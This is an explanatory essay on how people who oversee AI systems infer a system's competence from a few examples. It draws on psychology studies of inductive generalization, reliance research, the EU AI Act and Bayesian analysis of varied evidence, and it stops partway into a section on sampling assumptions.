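# How human overseers infer an AI system's competence from a handful of examples

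## What an overseer has to judge from a few examples

People who oversee an AI system see only a small part of its work, so they have to use the successes and failures they have watched to judge how it will do on other tasks. Psychologists call this inductive inference and have studied it for about fifty years, mostly with questions about animals and other everyday categories. Few of their experiments concern AI, so applying the findings to AI is often extrapolation.

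Suppose an office gives its staff an AI assistant built on a large language model. The manager responsible for it has seen it add up a column of invoices, solve a small algebra problem about prices and margins, and write a spreadsheet formula that worked. Now the staff want it to write emails to customers, summarize reports and translate letters. The manager has to decide whether that work can go out without anyone reading it first.

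The manager is the overseer, the person who must decide where people can rely on an AI system and where someone must check its work. Each of the three successes is an example, and an observed failure would be one too. When the overseer reasons from an example, the premise is the observed case, and the conclusion is the case or class of cases the overseer extends it to. A conclusion can be narrow (the assistant will translate this letter correctly) or wide (the assistant can do office work). A wide conclusion needs more support because a single bad email is enough to undermine it.

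In laboratory studies, people generalize more readily when the new case resembles the old one, when the example is typical of its category, and when the examples differ from one another. The manager's three examples are fairly similar, since all are calculations of a sort with an answer that anyone can verify. They differ from writing a tactful email to an angry customer, which has no such answer.

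Overseers can also reason from human difficulty, which is how hard a task is for people. Researchers usually measure it by the share of people who fail the task or the time they need for it. If 40% of office workers would get an algebra problem wrong and only 5% would get a routine email wrong, the algebra is harder for people. An overseer may then infer, perhaps wrongly, that an assistant that managed the algebra will manage the email.

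That conclusion needs two assumptions, which are easy to confuse. The ability model is the assumption that success depends on a single underlying ability and a single scale of task difficulty, so whoever succeeds at a hard task will probably succeed at easier ones. Human projection is the assumption that whatever makes a task hard for people, or makes two texts seem alike to them, does the same for the AI system. An assistant could fit the ability model but not human projection if its successes followed a consistent order of difficulty that differed from the human one, with algebra near the easy end and tactful emails near the hard end.

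### Competence and performance

The manager saw the system's performance but wants to know about its competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains performance as what a system does and competence as what it knows. The distinction comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky. A native English speaker may carelessly say "swimmed" and still know how to conjugate the verb.

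*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance and competence without using the word "knows", because whether an AI system knows anything is contested. Performance is how closely a system's behavior matches a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a similar definition from philosophy, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried".

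Both success and failure can be misleading evidence of competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the example of a student who passes by cheating, without knowing the material, and another who knows it but fails because of nerves. They add that researchers readily doubt that a language model's success shows competence, but are slower to doubt that a failure shows a lack of it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extreme case of the misleading failure. A model took the same mathematics test twice, with the same prompts and scoring. Only the limit on response length changed, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scored 0.08 percent with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18 percent with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit cut off almost every response before it reached an answer. When a manager receives a summary that stops halfway down the page, the cause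 may likewise be a length limit rather than the assistant's inability to summarize.

The cause of a low score is often harder to find. Millière and Rathkopf recount a dispute over letter-string puzzles, in which ABC becomes ABE and the solver must work out what MNO becomes. Language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles, but did worse when Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rearranged the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general competence for analogy. Webb and colleagues (2024) replied that the rearranged version also requires counting along the alphabet, which the models of the time did badly without a tool for running code. More low scores of the same kind would not have settled the dispute, because the two groups disagreed about how to interpret them.

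Successes can also mislead an overseer. A program with a giant table of memorized sums would add up many invoices correctly, but it would have no competence at addition, because it would fail on any sum missing from the table. Even without such a table, one correct answer is weak evidence of competence. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, found that leading models can solve an elementary task once and then fail on a repeat or a close variant. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, states the general rule that a single test result, whether a pass or a failure, does not prove whether a system has a capacity.

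An overseer still shouldn't explain away every failure. A failure that persists after someone has removed the likely obstacle is much better evidence of incompetence than the original failure was. Firestone gives the example of a chimpanzee named Nim. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but the shape of their vocal tract might have been the reason, so researchers taught Nim sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. The manager can do something similar on a small scale by rewording the request or lifting a length limit, then retrying the translation.

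Customers receive performances, so an overseer can sometimes ignore competence. If the office's software imposes the short limit and nobody can change it, the summaries will be useless whatever the model could do elsewhere. But the manager has not yet seen the model's emails or translations, and needs a claim about competence to have a reason to think that the observed successes bear on them. In *Position*, Jo and Wilson (2025) make the same point about benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare AI systems. They argue that a score looks like a direct measurement, but anyone who takes it as evidence of capability has already assumed a theory of what capability is. For an overseer who reasons from algebra to emails, that theory is the ability model, though it usually goes unstated.

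### Relying too much and relying too little

The manager can make two kinds of error. One is to let translations with mistakes go out unchecked. The other is to withhold work the assistant would have done correctly, or to have staff redo work it did correctly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Older research on automation calls roughly the same errors misuse and disuse, terms that *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) traces to Parasuraman and Riley (1997). That paper also adopts Lee and See's (2004) standard of good reliance, which is that trust should match the automation's actual reliability in the situation at hand. This standard is hard for the manager to meet because the task is translation and all the evidence comes from calculations.

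The two errors harm different people. When the manager relies on the assistant where it fails, the first person harmed is often someone who had no say in that decision, such as a customer who acts on a wrong delivery date in a translated letter, or a director who reads a summary that omits the report's main warning. The firm suffers later, if the mistake is discovered. When the manager withholds work that the assistant would have done well, staff spend hours rereading sound emails, the employer pays for those hours, and customers may wait longer for a reply. These losses are usually small, but they recur every day and are easy to overlook because nobody complains when a person writes an email that the assistant could have written.

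Both errors can also hide the evidence that would correct them. An unchecked mistake becomes an example only if someone notices it later, and a task the manager never gives the assistant produces no examples.

How much error is tolerable depends on the task, and the economist Joshua Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, puts this in a formula. Let B be the value of a correct answer, B₀ the value of doing the job without the AI system, and c the loss for each unit of squared error in the system's answer. Then define

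q = (B − B₀) / c.

Using the system is worthwhile only if the expected squared error on the task is smaller than q. The value of q is high for an informal note to a colleague, because a mistake in it does little harm, and low for the translation of a contract. The manager could therefore be right to check the translations but not the notes, even if the assistant were equally accurate at both.

Counting only one kind of error is a poor way to measure the quality of oversight. Suppose the assistant produces a hundred translations and ninety are correct. A manager who accepts them all makes ten errors of over-reliance and none of under-reliance, while one who rejects them all makes ninety errors of under-reliance and none of over-reliance. The first gets better results, but neither has told a good translation from a bad one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* uses "appropriate reliance" only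 for the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference. Under this definition, accepting everything from an accurate system is compliance rather than appropriate reliance.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* summarizes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021) in which an AI system's explanations made people more willing to accept its recommendations, whether they were right or wrong. An experimenter who counted only the correct recommendations that people accepted would have reported an improvement.

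### What testing and the law can supply

The manager cannot test the assistant on everything it will be asked to do. Every letter is a new input, and an email or a summary has no fixed definition of a correct answer. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws lessons from policing, contrasts this with older, narrower AI systems, whose inputs were bounded and whose tasks stayed the same across settings. Even the most ambitious benchmarks cover only a fraction of what a general-purpose system may have to do. Professional evaluators have the same trouble. The OECD's *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* notes that the International AI Safety Report of 2026 found that current techniques often fail to anticipate real-world performance.

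A published average score helps less than one might expect. Gans imagines a bridge in which two-meter spans alternate with eight-meter spans. The pylons represent tasks the AI system has mastered, and the spans represent the gaps between them, where the system has to interpolate and the risk grows with the length of the gap. The average span is five meters, but a person crossing the bridge covers four fifths of the distance on long spans, so the average weighted by distance is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Doubling the number of pylons would halve every span but leave the proportions unchanged. This is a stylized model, not a measurement, and it assumes that a user's tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. An office whose letters all resemble common ones might face shorter gaps on average. Users can learn from experience which tasks the system has mastered, though Gans shows that they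 learn slowly when tasks vary along many dimensions.

European law nevertheless requires some overseers to have this knowledge. Under the current text of the European Union's AI Act, people who oversee systems classed as high-risk must be in a position to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of those systems, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, and to monitor their operation (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The article does not mention the tendency to rely on it too little. The European Commission's *Article 26* obliges organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article specifies how many examples, or which ones, would give a person the required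 understanding.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act*.

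The office assistant would probably fall outside the high-risk rules. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, stresses in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that classification depends on a system's purpose and how an organization actually uses it. A system that answers employees' general questions can be classified differently from one that ranks job applicants. If the manager extended the assistant's work from letters to job applications, both the legal and the practical position could change.

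Jaggedness is the unevenness of an AI system's performance across tasks that people consider similar or equally hard. Measurements of AI errors have found a good deal of it. Gans treats it as an information problem. A system can be very good on average and still be hard to use well, because people who cannot see where it is weak give it tasks it does badly and keep for themselves tasks it does well. The question is which habits of generalization help an overseer, and which mislead, when a system's errors do not match what people find difficult.

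## Laboratory studies of how people generalize from a few cases

In the standard experiment on this kind of inference, psychologists tell people that one or two kinds of animal have some property and ask whether other kinds have it too. A typical problem looks like this:

> Robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter.
>
> Therefore, sparrows use serotonin as a neurotransmitter.

People rate how convincing the step from premise to conclusion is, or choose the stronger of two such arguments. Experimenters deliberately choose properties that few people know anything about, such as serotonin in birds, and call them blank properties. Since people cannot recall the answer, their judgments show how they use their other beliefs about the animals.

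An overseer faces the same kind of problem, with tasks in place of animals and "the assistant does this correctly" in place of the property. But doing a task correctly is not a blank property, because the office manager already has opinions about what makes work hard and may rely on those as well as on how similar two tasks seem.

### Similarity and typicality

*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews 25 years of these experiments and traces them back to Rips (1975). Rips asked people to imagine an island where every member of one species had a new contagious disease, and to estimate what proportion of another species would have it. He also had a map based on people's judgments of similarity, where animals that people consider alike lie close together and the category itself ("bird" or "mammal") has a position too. For each problem, Rips could measure how far the infected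 species was from the other species and from the category.

Similarity and typicality both predicted people's estimates. People generalized more strongly from rabbits to dogs than from rabbits to bears (the similarity effect). They also generalized more strongly from bluejays than from geese, because a bluejay is a more typical bird (the typicality effect).

The typicality of the conclusion made no difference in Rips's data. All else being equal, people were as willing to draw a conclusion about geese as about bluejays. An inference from a typical animal to an unusual one should therefore seem stronger than the reverse. Later experimenters, using animals chosen for the purpose, did find a small effect of the conclusion's typicality.

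It is less clear whether the premise's typicality matters apart from similarity. Typical animals resemble many others, so the two are hard to separate. Some experimenters have invented categories of cartoon rocket ships so they could control exactly how many features any two ships shared. When a new ship was equally similar to a typical and an unusual ship, people showed no preference for generalizing from the typical one. The same people did show the usual typicality effect with familiar categories. The effect may therefore depend on knowledge that people don't have about invented categories, or similarity may fully explain it.

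### The choices of 80 students

Osherson, Smith and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, gave 80 students pairs of arguments and asked which argument's facts gave the better reason to believe its conclusion. Typicality and similarity both had very strong effects. Seventy-three students thought a fact about robins was better evidence about all birds than the same fact about penguins, and 76 found it easier to extend a property of robins to sparrows than to geese.

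The third result, known as the diversity effect, was that students judged hippos and hamsters together to be better evidence about all mammals than hippos and rhinos, by 59 to 21. A rhino is so much like a hippo that learning about both is hardly better than learning about one. If hippos and hamsters share a property, it is more plausible that mammals of all sizes have it.

Extra evidence sometimes made an argument seem weaker. When an added premise concerned an animal outside the category in question, 68 students preferred the argument without it and 12 preferred the argument with it. Heit describes a similar case in which people told that flies need magnesium to reproduce are fairly willing to infer that bees do too, but become less willing when told that orangutans also need it. One explanation is that mentioning orangutans makes people think of animals in general rather than insects,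 and flies are not very typical animals.

In the last result, students compared two conclusions drawn from the same fact about robins, one about all birds and one about ostriches. They judged the conclusion about all birds better supported, by 52 to 28. This is a plain error, because anything true of all birds is also true of ostriches, so the conclusion about all birds cannot be more probable. Osherson and colleagues called it the inclusion fallacy. Students apparently judged by similarity, since robins seem close to the general idea of a bird and far from an ostrich.

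Each of these counts comes from a single pair of arguments, so something peculiar to hamsters or ostriches might have affected it. Also, if typicality matters, the inference from mice to bats should seem stronger than the reverse, but the students split evenly. A reliable difference appeared only when the researchers mixed the pair with others and told people that one argument is always at least slightly better.

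The diversity effect has support from a stricter test. López (1995) told people that one kind of mammal, such as lions, had a property, and let them check one more kind before deciding whether all mammals had it. They consistently preferred checking goats to checking leopards. They were seeking diverse evidence, as an overseer has to do when deciding what to try next.

### The similarity-coverage model

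Osherson and colleagues explained their results with a formula for how strong an argument will seem:

strength = *a* × similarity + (1 − *a*) × coverage

Similarity is how closely the conclusion resembles the premise most like it. If the premises are about lions and mice and the conclusion is about tigers, similarity depends only on how closely tigers resemble lions.

Coverage measures how well the premises represent the smallest category that contains both them and the conclusion. For lions, mice and tigers, that category is mammals. Coverage is calculated by measuring how similar each member of the category is to the premise it most resembles, then averaging these similarities.

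The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much similarity counts relative to coverage. If the conclusion is a whole category that contains the premises, the two terms are equal and the strength equals the coverage.

Suppose the office work in the manager's problem consists of six tasks. Arithmetic, algebra and spreadsheet formulas form a number group, and emails, summaries and translations form a language group. Each task has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.8 to the others in its group, and 0.2 to those in the other group. These numbers are invented, but people's ratings might produce similar ones.

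If the manager has seen successes at arithmetic and algebra, their coverage of office work is

(1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.57.

If the two successes were at arithmetic and an email, it is

(1 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 6 = 0.87.

The second pair has much better coverage because every task closely resembles one of the examples. The manager actually saw three successes, all on tasks involving numbers. The third, a spreadsheet formula, raises coverage only from 0.57 to 0.60. If it had been an email, coverage would have been 0.90.

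The formula also reproduces the inclusion fallacy. Suppose the manager has seen the assistant do only arithmetic, and *a* is 0.5. The conclusion that the assistant can do all six tasks has a strength of 0.53, the coverage of arithmetic alone. The conclusion that it can translate has a strength of 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.53 = 0.37. A manager who reasoned this way would be more confident in the assistant's office work as a whole than in its translations, even though translation is part of office work.

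An outside premise also weakens the argument, though only slightly with these numbers. The argument from successes at arithmetic and algebra to the conclusion that the assistant can do all number tasks has a strength of 0.93. Adding a success at writing an email lowers the strength to 0.92, because the smallest category that contains all the tasks is now office work rather than number tasks.

The formula describes how convincing an argument seems to a person, based on that person's own judgments of similarity. A coverage of 0.87 is a good guide to the assistant only if the tasks that person considers similar are also tasks the assistant tends to get right or wrong together. If the assistant failed on long documents and succeeded on short ones, whatever the subject, a short sum and a short email would be nearly the same example, and a manager reassured by their variety would be relying on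 human projection.

### A rival account based on features

Sloman (1993) explained many of the same results without categories. In his model, as Heit describes it, a simple neural network learns to associate the features of the premise animals with the new property. The features of the conclusion animal then activate the property more or less strongly. Similar animals share features, so the model produces the similarity effect. It also produces the diversity effect, because diverse premises strengthen more connections.

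Sloman's model predicts some errors better than the similarity-coverage model does. People rate the inference from all animals to all mammals as stronger than the inference from all animals to all reptiles, although both are certain. The similarity-coverage model assigns both inferences the maximum strength. Sloman's model rates the inference to mammals as stronger because people's idea of an animal has more in common with a mammal than with a reptile. A reminder can prevent this kind of error. After reading that all sparrows are animals, people no longer treat a fact about all animals as weak evidence about sparrows.

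The feature model gives a premise's typicality no separate role, so it cannot explain why typicality increased generalization in Rips's data even after he had allowed for similarity.

The two accounts differ on whether an overseer needs a category such as "office work" in mind. On Sloman's account, the manager only compares the features of the tasks. On Osherson and colleagues' account, someone judging translation alone must first think of a wider category that includes both translation and the tasks already observed. Later experiments give the second account some support. British students preferred diverse evidence when the conclusion was about all mammals. They did so less often, and not reliably, when it was about one kind of mammal, such as foxes, perhaps because they didn't think of the wider category without a prompt.

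### The number of examples and the kind of property

More examples usually make a generalization seem stronger, but the size of the effect depends on how uniform people think the category is. Heit describes an experiment by Nisbett and colleagues (1983) in which people imagined an island, heard that one, three or twenty members of a tribe there were obese, and estimated how many of the rest were. Few generalized to the tribe from a single member, but most were ready to conclude that nearly all of an unfamiliar substance called floridium conducted electricity after hearing that one sample did.

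The same people would generalize from one member of the tribe if the property was skin color. They used their beliefs about how much each property varies within a group to decide how much evidence they needed. It would therefore matter a good deal whether overseers think of an AI system's accuracy as more like conductivity or more like obesity. Someone who expects a computer program to behave the same way every time might generalize from a single example, which would be a mistake if the system's performance is jagged.

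The property being generalized also affects which similarities people consider. In an experiment by Heit and Rubinstein (1994), people extended an anatomical property to hawks more readily from chickens than from tigers. When the property was about feeding or hunting, they generalized more readily from tigers. Neither the similarity-coverage model nor Sloman's can explain this without further assumptions, because each assigns a pair of animals a single fixed similarity.

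A less similar example is sometimes more convincing. Smith and colleagues (1993) found that people are more willing to believe that German shepherds can bite through barbed wire if they hear that poodles can than if they hear that Dobermans can, even though Dobermans are much more like German shepherds. Smith and colleagues proposed that people assume the feat requires a minimum of strength and ferocity, and lower that minimum when they learn that a weak dog can do it. Heit points out that the diversity effect could also be responsible. People may already assume that some fierce dog can bite through the wire, in which case a poodle adds variety that a Doberman would not.

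The dog problem is the classic result closest to reasoning from human difficulty. People rank the dogs by strength, much as an overseer ranks tasks by difficulty when using an AI system's performance on algebra to predict its performance on emails. An overseer who judged by similarity would not make that prediction, because the two tasks have little in common. The animal experiments cannot show which approach people mostly use to judge an AI system, because most of them use blank properties to prevent rankings like the one by strength.

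### Reasoning from causes

*A Relevance Theory of Induction* (Medin, Coley and colleagues, 2003) argued that similarity and coverage are special cases of relevance. On this account, people assume that whoever presents a premise chose it for a reason, and they look for what makes it relevant to the conclusion. They settle on whatever comes to mind easily and most affects their beliefs.

The idea came partly from an interview with a tree expert. The researchers asked him whether a disease found in river birches or one found in white oaks was more likely to affect all trees. He chose the birch disease, because birches catch everything and "if one gets it they all get it." When the next question included a ginkgo disease, he chose that one, because ginkgos are so resistant that anything able to infect them must be very powerful. He remarked that he seemed to have contradicted himself, but Medin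 and colleagues think he had not, because in each case he used the most striking thing he knew about the tree.

They then tested whether ordinary students would reason this way about familiar animals and plants. Their 204 participants, in the United States, Australia and Belgium, rated arguments on a scale from 1 to 9. Some arguments had a diverse pair of premises with an obvious causal link. Robins and worms, for example, are less alike than robins and iguanas, but robins eat worms. A property could pass from worms to robins through food, in which case finding it in both would be weak evidence that goldfish have it too.

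The causal link slightly reversed the diversity effect. On average, students rated the diverse but linked pairs 3.89 and the less diverse pairs 4.10. The difference was statistically significant overall, but only six of the nine items showed it. About a third of the students mentioned the causal link when explaining their ratings of the linked pairs.

Other predictions had mixed results:

- Students rated arguments higher when the causal direction ran from premise to conclusion, as from gazelles to the lions that eat them, than when it ran the other way (4.69 against 4.12).
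- Adding a conclusion could make an argument seem stronger. An inference from grain to both mice and hawks is more demanding than an inference from grain to either one, but mice supply the link between grain and hawks. Arguments of this sort averaged 4.25 with both conclusions and 3.65 with one.
- A causal link was about as persuasive as similarity, but not reliably more so.
- The researchers expected that adding mosquitoes to an argument from humans to oaks would weaken it, because mosquitoes can infect humans but not oaks. On average, arguments of this kind became stronger.

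Another of their results is more relevant to the manager. People were more willing to generalize to buffalo from brown bears alone than from brown bears, polar bears and grizzly bears together. Across arguments of this kind, adding the extra premises lowered ratings from 5.17 to 4.63. Three bears in a row suggest that the property is specific to bears. The similarity-coverage model cannot explain the drop, because all these animals are mammals and adding another mammal never reduces coverage of mammals.

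The two theories therefore predict different effects from the manager's third calculation. Under the similarity-coverage formula, it should very slightly raise confidence in the assistant's office work. If people treat it like the third bear, it should lower their confidence in the assistant's emails, because it suggests that the assistant is a tool for numbers. Nobody has settled which prediction is right for animals, let alone for AI systems.

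One piece of evidence for relevance theory has not held up well. Medin and colleagues reported that a shared feature could also reverse the diversity effect. For example, penguins and polar bears call to mind cold climates and so seem a poor basis for conclusions about other animals. Their Belgian raters had judged most pairs of this kind to be the more diverse ones, but when other researchers asked British students, they rated penguins and polar bears as more alike than penguins and eagles. By the students' ratings, the result is an ordinary diversity effect. This objection does not apply to the causal cases, since robins and worms are clearly very different.

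Medin and colleagues concede that their notions of effort and effect can seem vague. The similarity-coverage model makes more definite predictions, because researchers can collect similarity ratings in advance and calculate what the model predicts. But it leaves out knowledge that people plainly use when they have it.

### Experts and the Itza' Maya

Most of the people in these experiments were university students, who tend to know little about animals. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, a 2005 chapter by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, describes studies of people who knew more. López and colleagues (1997) compared students in Michigan with the Itza' Maya of Guatemala, who depend on local plants and animals for their living. Each group heard about two pairs of local mammals, each pair with a different disease, and judged which disease was more likely to affect all the mammals in the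 area. The students chose the disease of the more diverse pair 96 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for the Itza'.

Culture alone does not explain the difference. American tree experts who answered similar questions about trees also did not choose the diverse pair reliably more often than chance. In 56 percent of their explanations, they mentioned causes or ecology, such as how widely a tree is planted or how well it resists disease. Heit reports, however, that Korean students do show the diversity effect and that the Itza' also use diversity in some situations. When López and colleagues asked how to check several bags of corn, the Itza' tended to prefer inspecting one cob from each of two bags to two cobs from the same bag.

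The experts understood the value of variety, but they had better information about how diseases spread and used that instead. An experiment with commercial fishermen, which Coley and colleagues also describe, shows that experts may use such knowledge for some properties and not others. When two sea creatures shared an unnamed property, the fishermen extended it to similar creatures, as students did. When the two shared a disease, the fishermen extended it especially to the animals that prey on them, while students generalized it the same way as the unnamed property.

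Using this kind of knowledge seems to take time. Coley and colleagues asked musicians and composers, as well as people with little musical training, to rate arguments about which composers use a certain technique on a scale from 1 to 7. An argument that generalizes from Bach and Bob Marley to all composers, for example, has more diverse premises than one that generalizes from Bach and Beethoven. The researchers classified the arguments as strong or weak based on similarity and coverage.

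| Group | Time before answering | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | At least 15 seconds | 4.45 | 2.80 |
| Experts | At least 15 seconds | 4.18 | 3.53 |
| Novices | Hurried | 4.02 | 3.00 |
| Experts | Hurried | 4.24 | 3.02 |

The experts did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of argument when they had time to think, but when hurried they distinguished them much as the novices did. The result needs a larger test, because each group had only 11 or 12 people and the unhurried experts leaned in the same direction as everyone else. If the result holds, an overseer who knows a lot about an AI system's weaknesses may still judge by resemblance when short of time.

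### Children and individual differences

Studies suggest that children generalize by similarity before they consider how diverse the examples are, though Heit finds the evidence mixed. Children as young as four generalize more to things that are similar to the examples. López and colleagues (1992) found no preference for diverse evidence in five-year-olds, and found one in nine-year-olds only when the conclusion was about a broad category such as animals.

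The difficulty may come partly from the questions. Heit and Hahn (1999) asked children about dolls and hats instead of the hidden properties of animals. One girl played with three very different dolls and another with three Barbies, and the children had to decide which girl would like a new kind of doll. Children aged five to eight followed the diversity principle 74 percent of the time. They could apparently use variety as evidence when they understood the subject well.

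Adults also vary in how much weight they give diverse evidence. British students who scored higher on a test of cognitive ability gave it somewhat more weight. The correlation was weak and may reflect something other than reasoning ability, such as how carefully people worked through a long questionnaire. Most students prefer evidence from hippos and hamsters to evidence from hippos and rhinos, but that doesn't mean every overseer will look for variety.

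### What the effects predict about judging AI systems

None of these experiments involved an AI system. Participants were also told only about things that have the property, whereas an overseer sees failures as well as successes. People may generalize from a failure to a different extent than from a success.

The table lists predictions about overseers, extrapolated from the laboratory effects. Only experiments in which people judge AI answers can test them. The predictions concern what people will believe, not whether probability theory would support those beliefs or whether the way someone selected the examples should change them.

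| Laboratory effect | Prediction about judging an AI system |
|---|---|
| Similarity effect | After a correct algebra answer, overseers will trust the system more with a spreadsheet formula than with an email. |
| Typicality effect | Success at a routine email will raise confidence in the system's office work more than success at an unusual office task. |
| Diversity effect | One calculation and one email will raise confidence in untried tasks more than two calculations will. |
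| Beliefs about uniformity | Overseers who expect software to perform evenly will generalize from fewer examples. |
| Premise from outside the category | Success at a remote task, such as composing a song, may slightly lower confidence in the system's bookkeeping. |
| Inclusion fallacy | Some overseers will be more confident that the system can do office work in general than that it can do one unusual office task. |
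| Causal knowledge | Overseers who know why the system fails will rely less on how alike or how varied the examples look. |
| Time pressure | Knowledgeable overseers will go back to judging by resemblance when they are in a hurry. |

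## What probability theory says about when such generalizations are sound

We can use probability theory to check whether people's preference for varied examples is sound. An overseer can list the rival hypotheses about the system's competence, work out how probable the observed examples would be under each, and see how well supported each one remains.

### Varied examples rule out rival hypotheses

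In the earlier example of six office tasks, three with numbers and three with language, the manager might start with three equally likely hypotheses: the assistant is reliable at number tasks only, at language tasks only, or at both. Bayes's rule gives the new probability of each hypothesis after an example. It equals the hypothesis's old probability times the probability of the example if that hypothesis is true, divided by the sum of these products for all three hypotheses.

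In the simplest version, the assistant always succeeds where it is reliable and always fails elsewhere. Successes at arithmetic and algebra then rule out the language-only hypothesis and leave the other two at 50% each. Successes at arithmetic and writing an email rule out both narrow hypotheses, so the assistant must be reliable at everything.

Real successes are weaker evidence of reliability, because an unreliable system is sometimes right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the assistant succeeds 90% of the time where it is reliable and 30% of the time elsewhere.

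| Observed successes | Numbers only | Language only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Two calculations | 47% | 5% | 47% |
| Three calculations | 49% | 2% | 49% |
| One calculation, one email | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Two calculations, one email | 23% | 8% | 69% |

A correct calculation is equally likely under the first and third hypotheses, so no number of calculations can distinguish them. A manager who tests only calculations will never be more than 50% confident that the assistant can do both kinds of work. Testing it on an email helps distinguish the two hypotheses whether it succeeds or fails. If the assistant had failed at the email after two correct calculations, the probability that it can do both would have dropped to 12%.

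The similarity-coverage model also favors the varied pair, but because the examples resemble more of the tasks. In the probabilistic account, the varied pair is better because it contradicts more of the rival hypotheses. These two reasons can favor different pairs. Suppose the assistant's errors depend on length rather than subject, so the rival hypotheses are "short documents only", "long documents only" and "both". A short sum and a short email then leave the probability of "both" at 47%, just as two calculations did before. A short email and a long email raise it to 60%, even though they look much more alike.

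Varying the examples therefore helps only if they differ in a feature that affects the system's errors. An overseer who doesn't know which feature that is can change several at once, for instance by following a short sum with a long email. A success on the email would then count against several narrow hypotheses, but a failure would be harder to interpret because either the length or the subject might have caused it.

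### Exceptions when the reports are unreliable

The general principle, which philosophers of science call the variety-of-evidence thesis, is that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence does. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments* (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001) describes the thesis and shows that it can fail when the source of the evidence may be unreliable.

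The manager may well be in this position with translations. A manager who can't read Portuguese has to ask a colleague whether the letter is right, and the colleague may be careless or too polite to criticize it.

Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, treat such a source as an instrument that is either fully reliable, with probability *r*, or useless. A reliable instrument always reports the truth, while a useless one gives a positive report with a fixed probability *a*, whatever the truth is. A run of positive reports can then change beliefs about both the hypothesis and the instrument.

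Two approvals of the same letter would seem to be worth more from two colleagues than from one colleague asked twice. In this model, though, the single colleague is better whenever

(1 − *r*)(1 − *a*) > 1/2.

Suppose that each reviewer has a 20% chance of being reliable (*r* = 0.2) and that an unreliable reviewer approves one letter in five (*a* = 0.2). Suppose also that the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant can translate, and that a correct letter would prove it can. Two approvals from one colleague raise that probability to 88%, while one approval from each of two colleagues raises it to only 84%. An unreliable reviewer would seldom approve two letters in a row, so the repeated approval suggests that this reviewer is reliable.

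The example oddly assumes that an unreliable source answers at random. A colleague who approves work out of politeness will approve the same letter again. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, made this kind of objection and showed that the counterexample disappears when the random source is replaced with a systematically biased one. Claveau found other exceptions when sources were partly independent of each other, but only if they were at least 82% likely to be unreliable.

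Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, kept the biased source and found exceptions to the thesis even when that source is probably reliable. Their numbers fit a case in which the colleague is 75% likely to be a good judge. A bad judge has a 33% chance of approving everything and otherwise rejects everything. The manager tests the assistant on passages so full of puns that a competent translator would have only a 33% chance of translating each one successfully, and an incompetent translator a 1% chance.

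If the manager starts with a 50% probability that the assistant is competent, the colleague's first approval raises it to 79%. A second approval of the same passage doesn't change it, but approval of a different passage lowers it to 67%. Even a competent assistant is unlikely to do this well twice in a row, so the manager should begin to suspect that the colleague approves everything. The probability of that rises from 8% to 39% after the first approval and to 67% after the approval of the second passage.

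It is hard to say how common such cases are. Claveau and Grenier calculated that repeating a test is better than running a different one in 28% of the possible combinations of settings when one source makes both reports, and in 18% when two independent sources make them. These percentages don't estimate how often the problem arises in practice. Such cases never arise if a competent system is at least as likely to pass the test as an incompetent one is to fail it. Impressive feats usually lack this property, because most competent systems would fail at them too. Many medical screening tests also lack it, which Claveau and Grenier cite as evidence that such tests are not unusual.

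Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, replied that Claveau's way of measuring partial independence is inconsistent in two ways. That objection does not affect the pun case, which involves no partial independence. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the variety of evidence thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

For an overseer, the exceptions mainly show that it matters who checks the answers. They disappear if the manager can verify each answer directly, because *r* is then 1. In the biased-source model, two positive reports from independent reviewers always provide more support than two from the same reviewer.

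### How the overseer came by the examples

So far the manager has chosen the tasks before knowing how the assistant would do, but often someone else chooses them, already knowing the results. In *Sampling Assumptions in Inductive Generalization*, Navarro, Dry and Lee describe two extreme assumptions about where examples come from. Strong sampling assumes that someone picked the examples because they have the property in question, while weak sampling assumes that the choice had nothing to do with the property.

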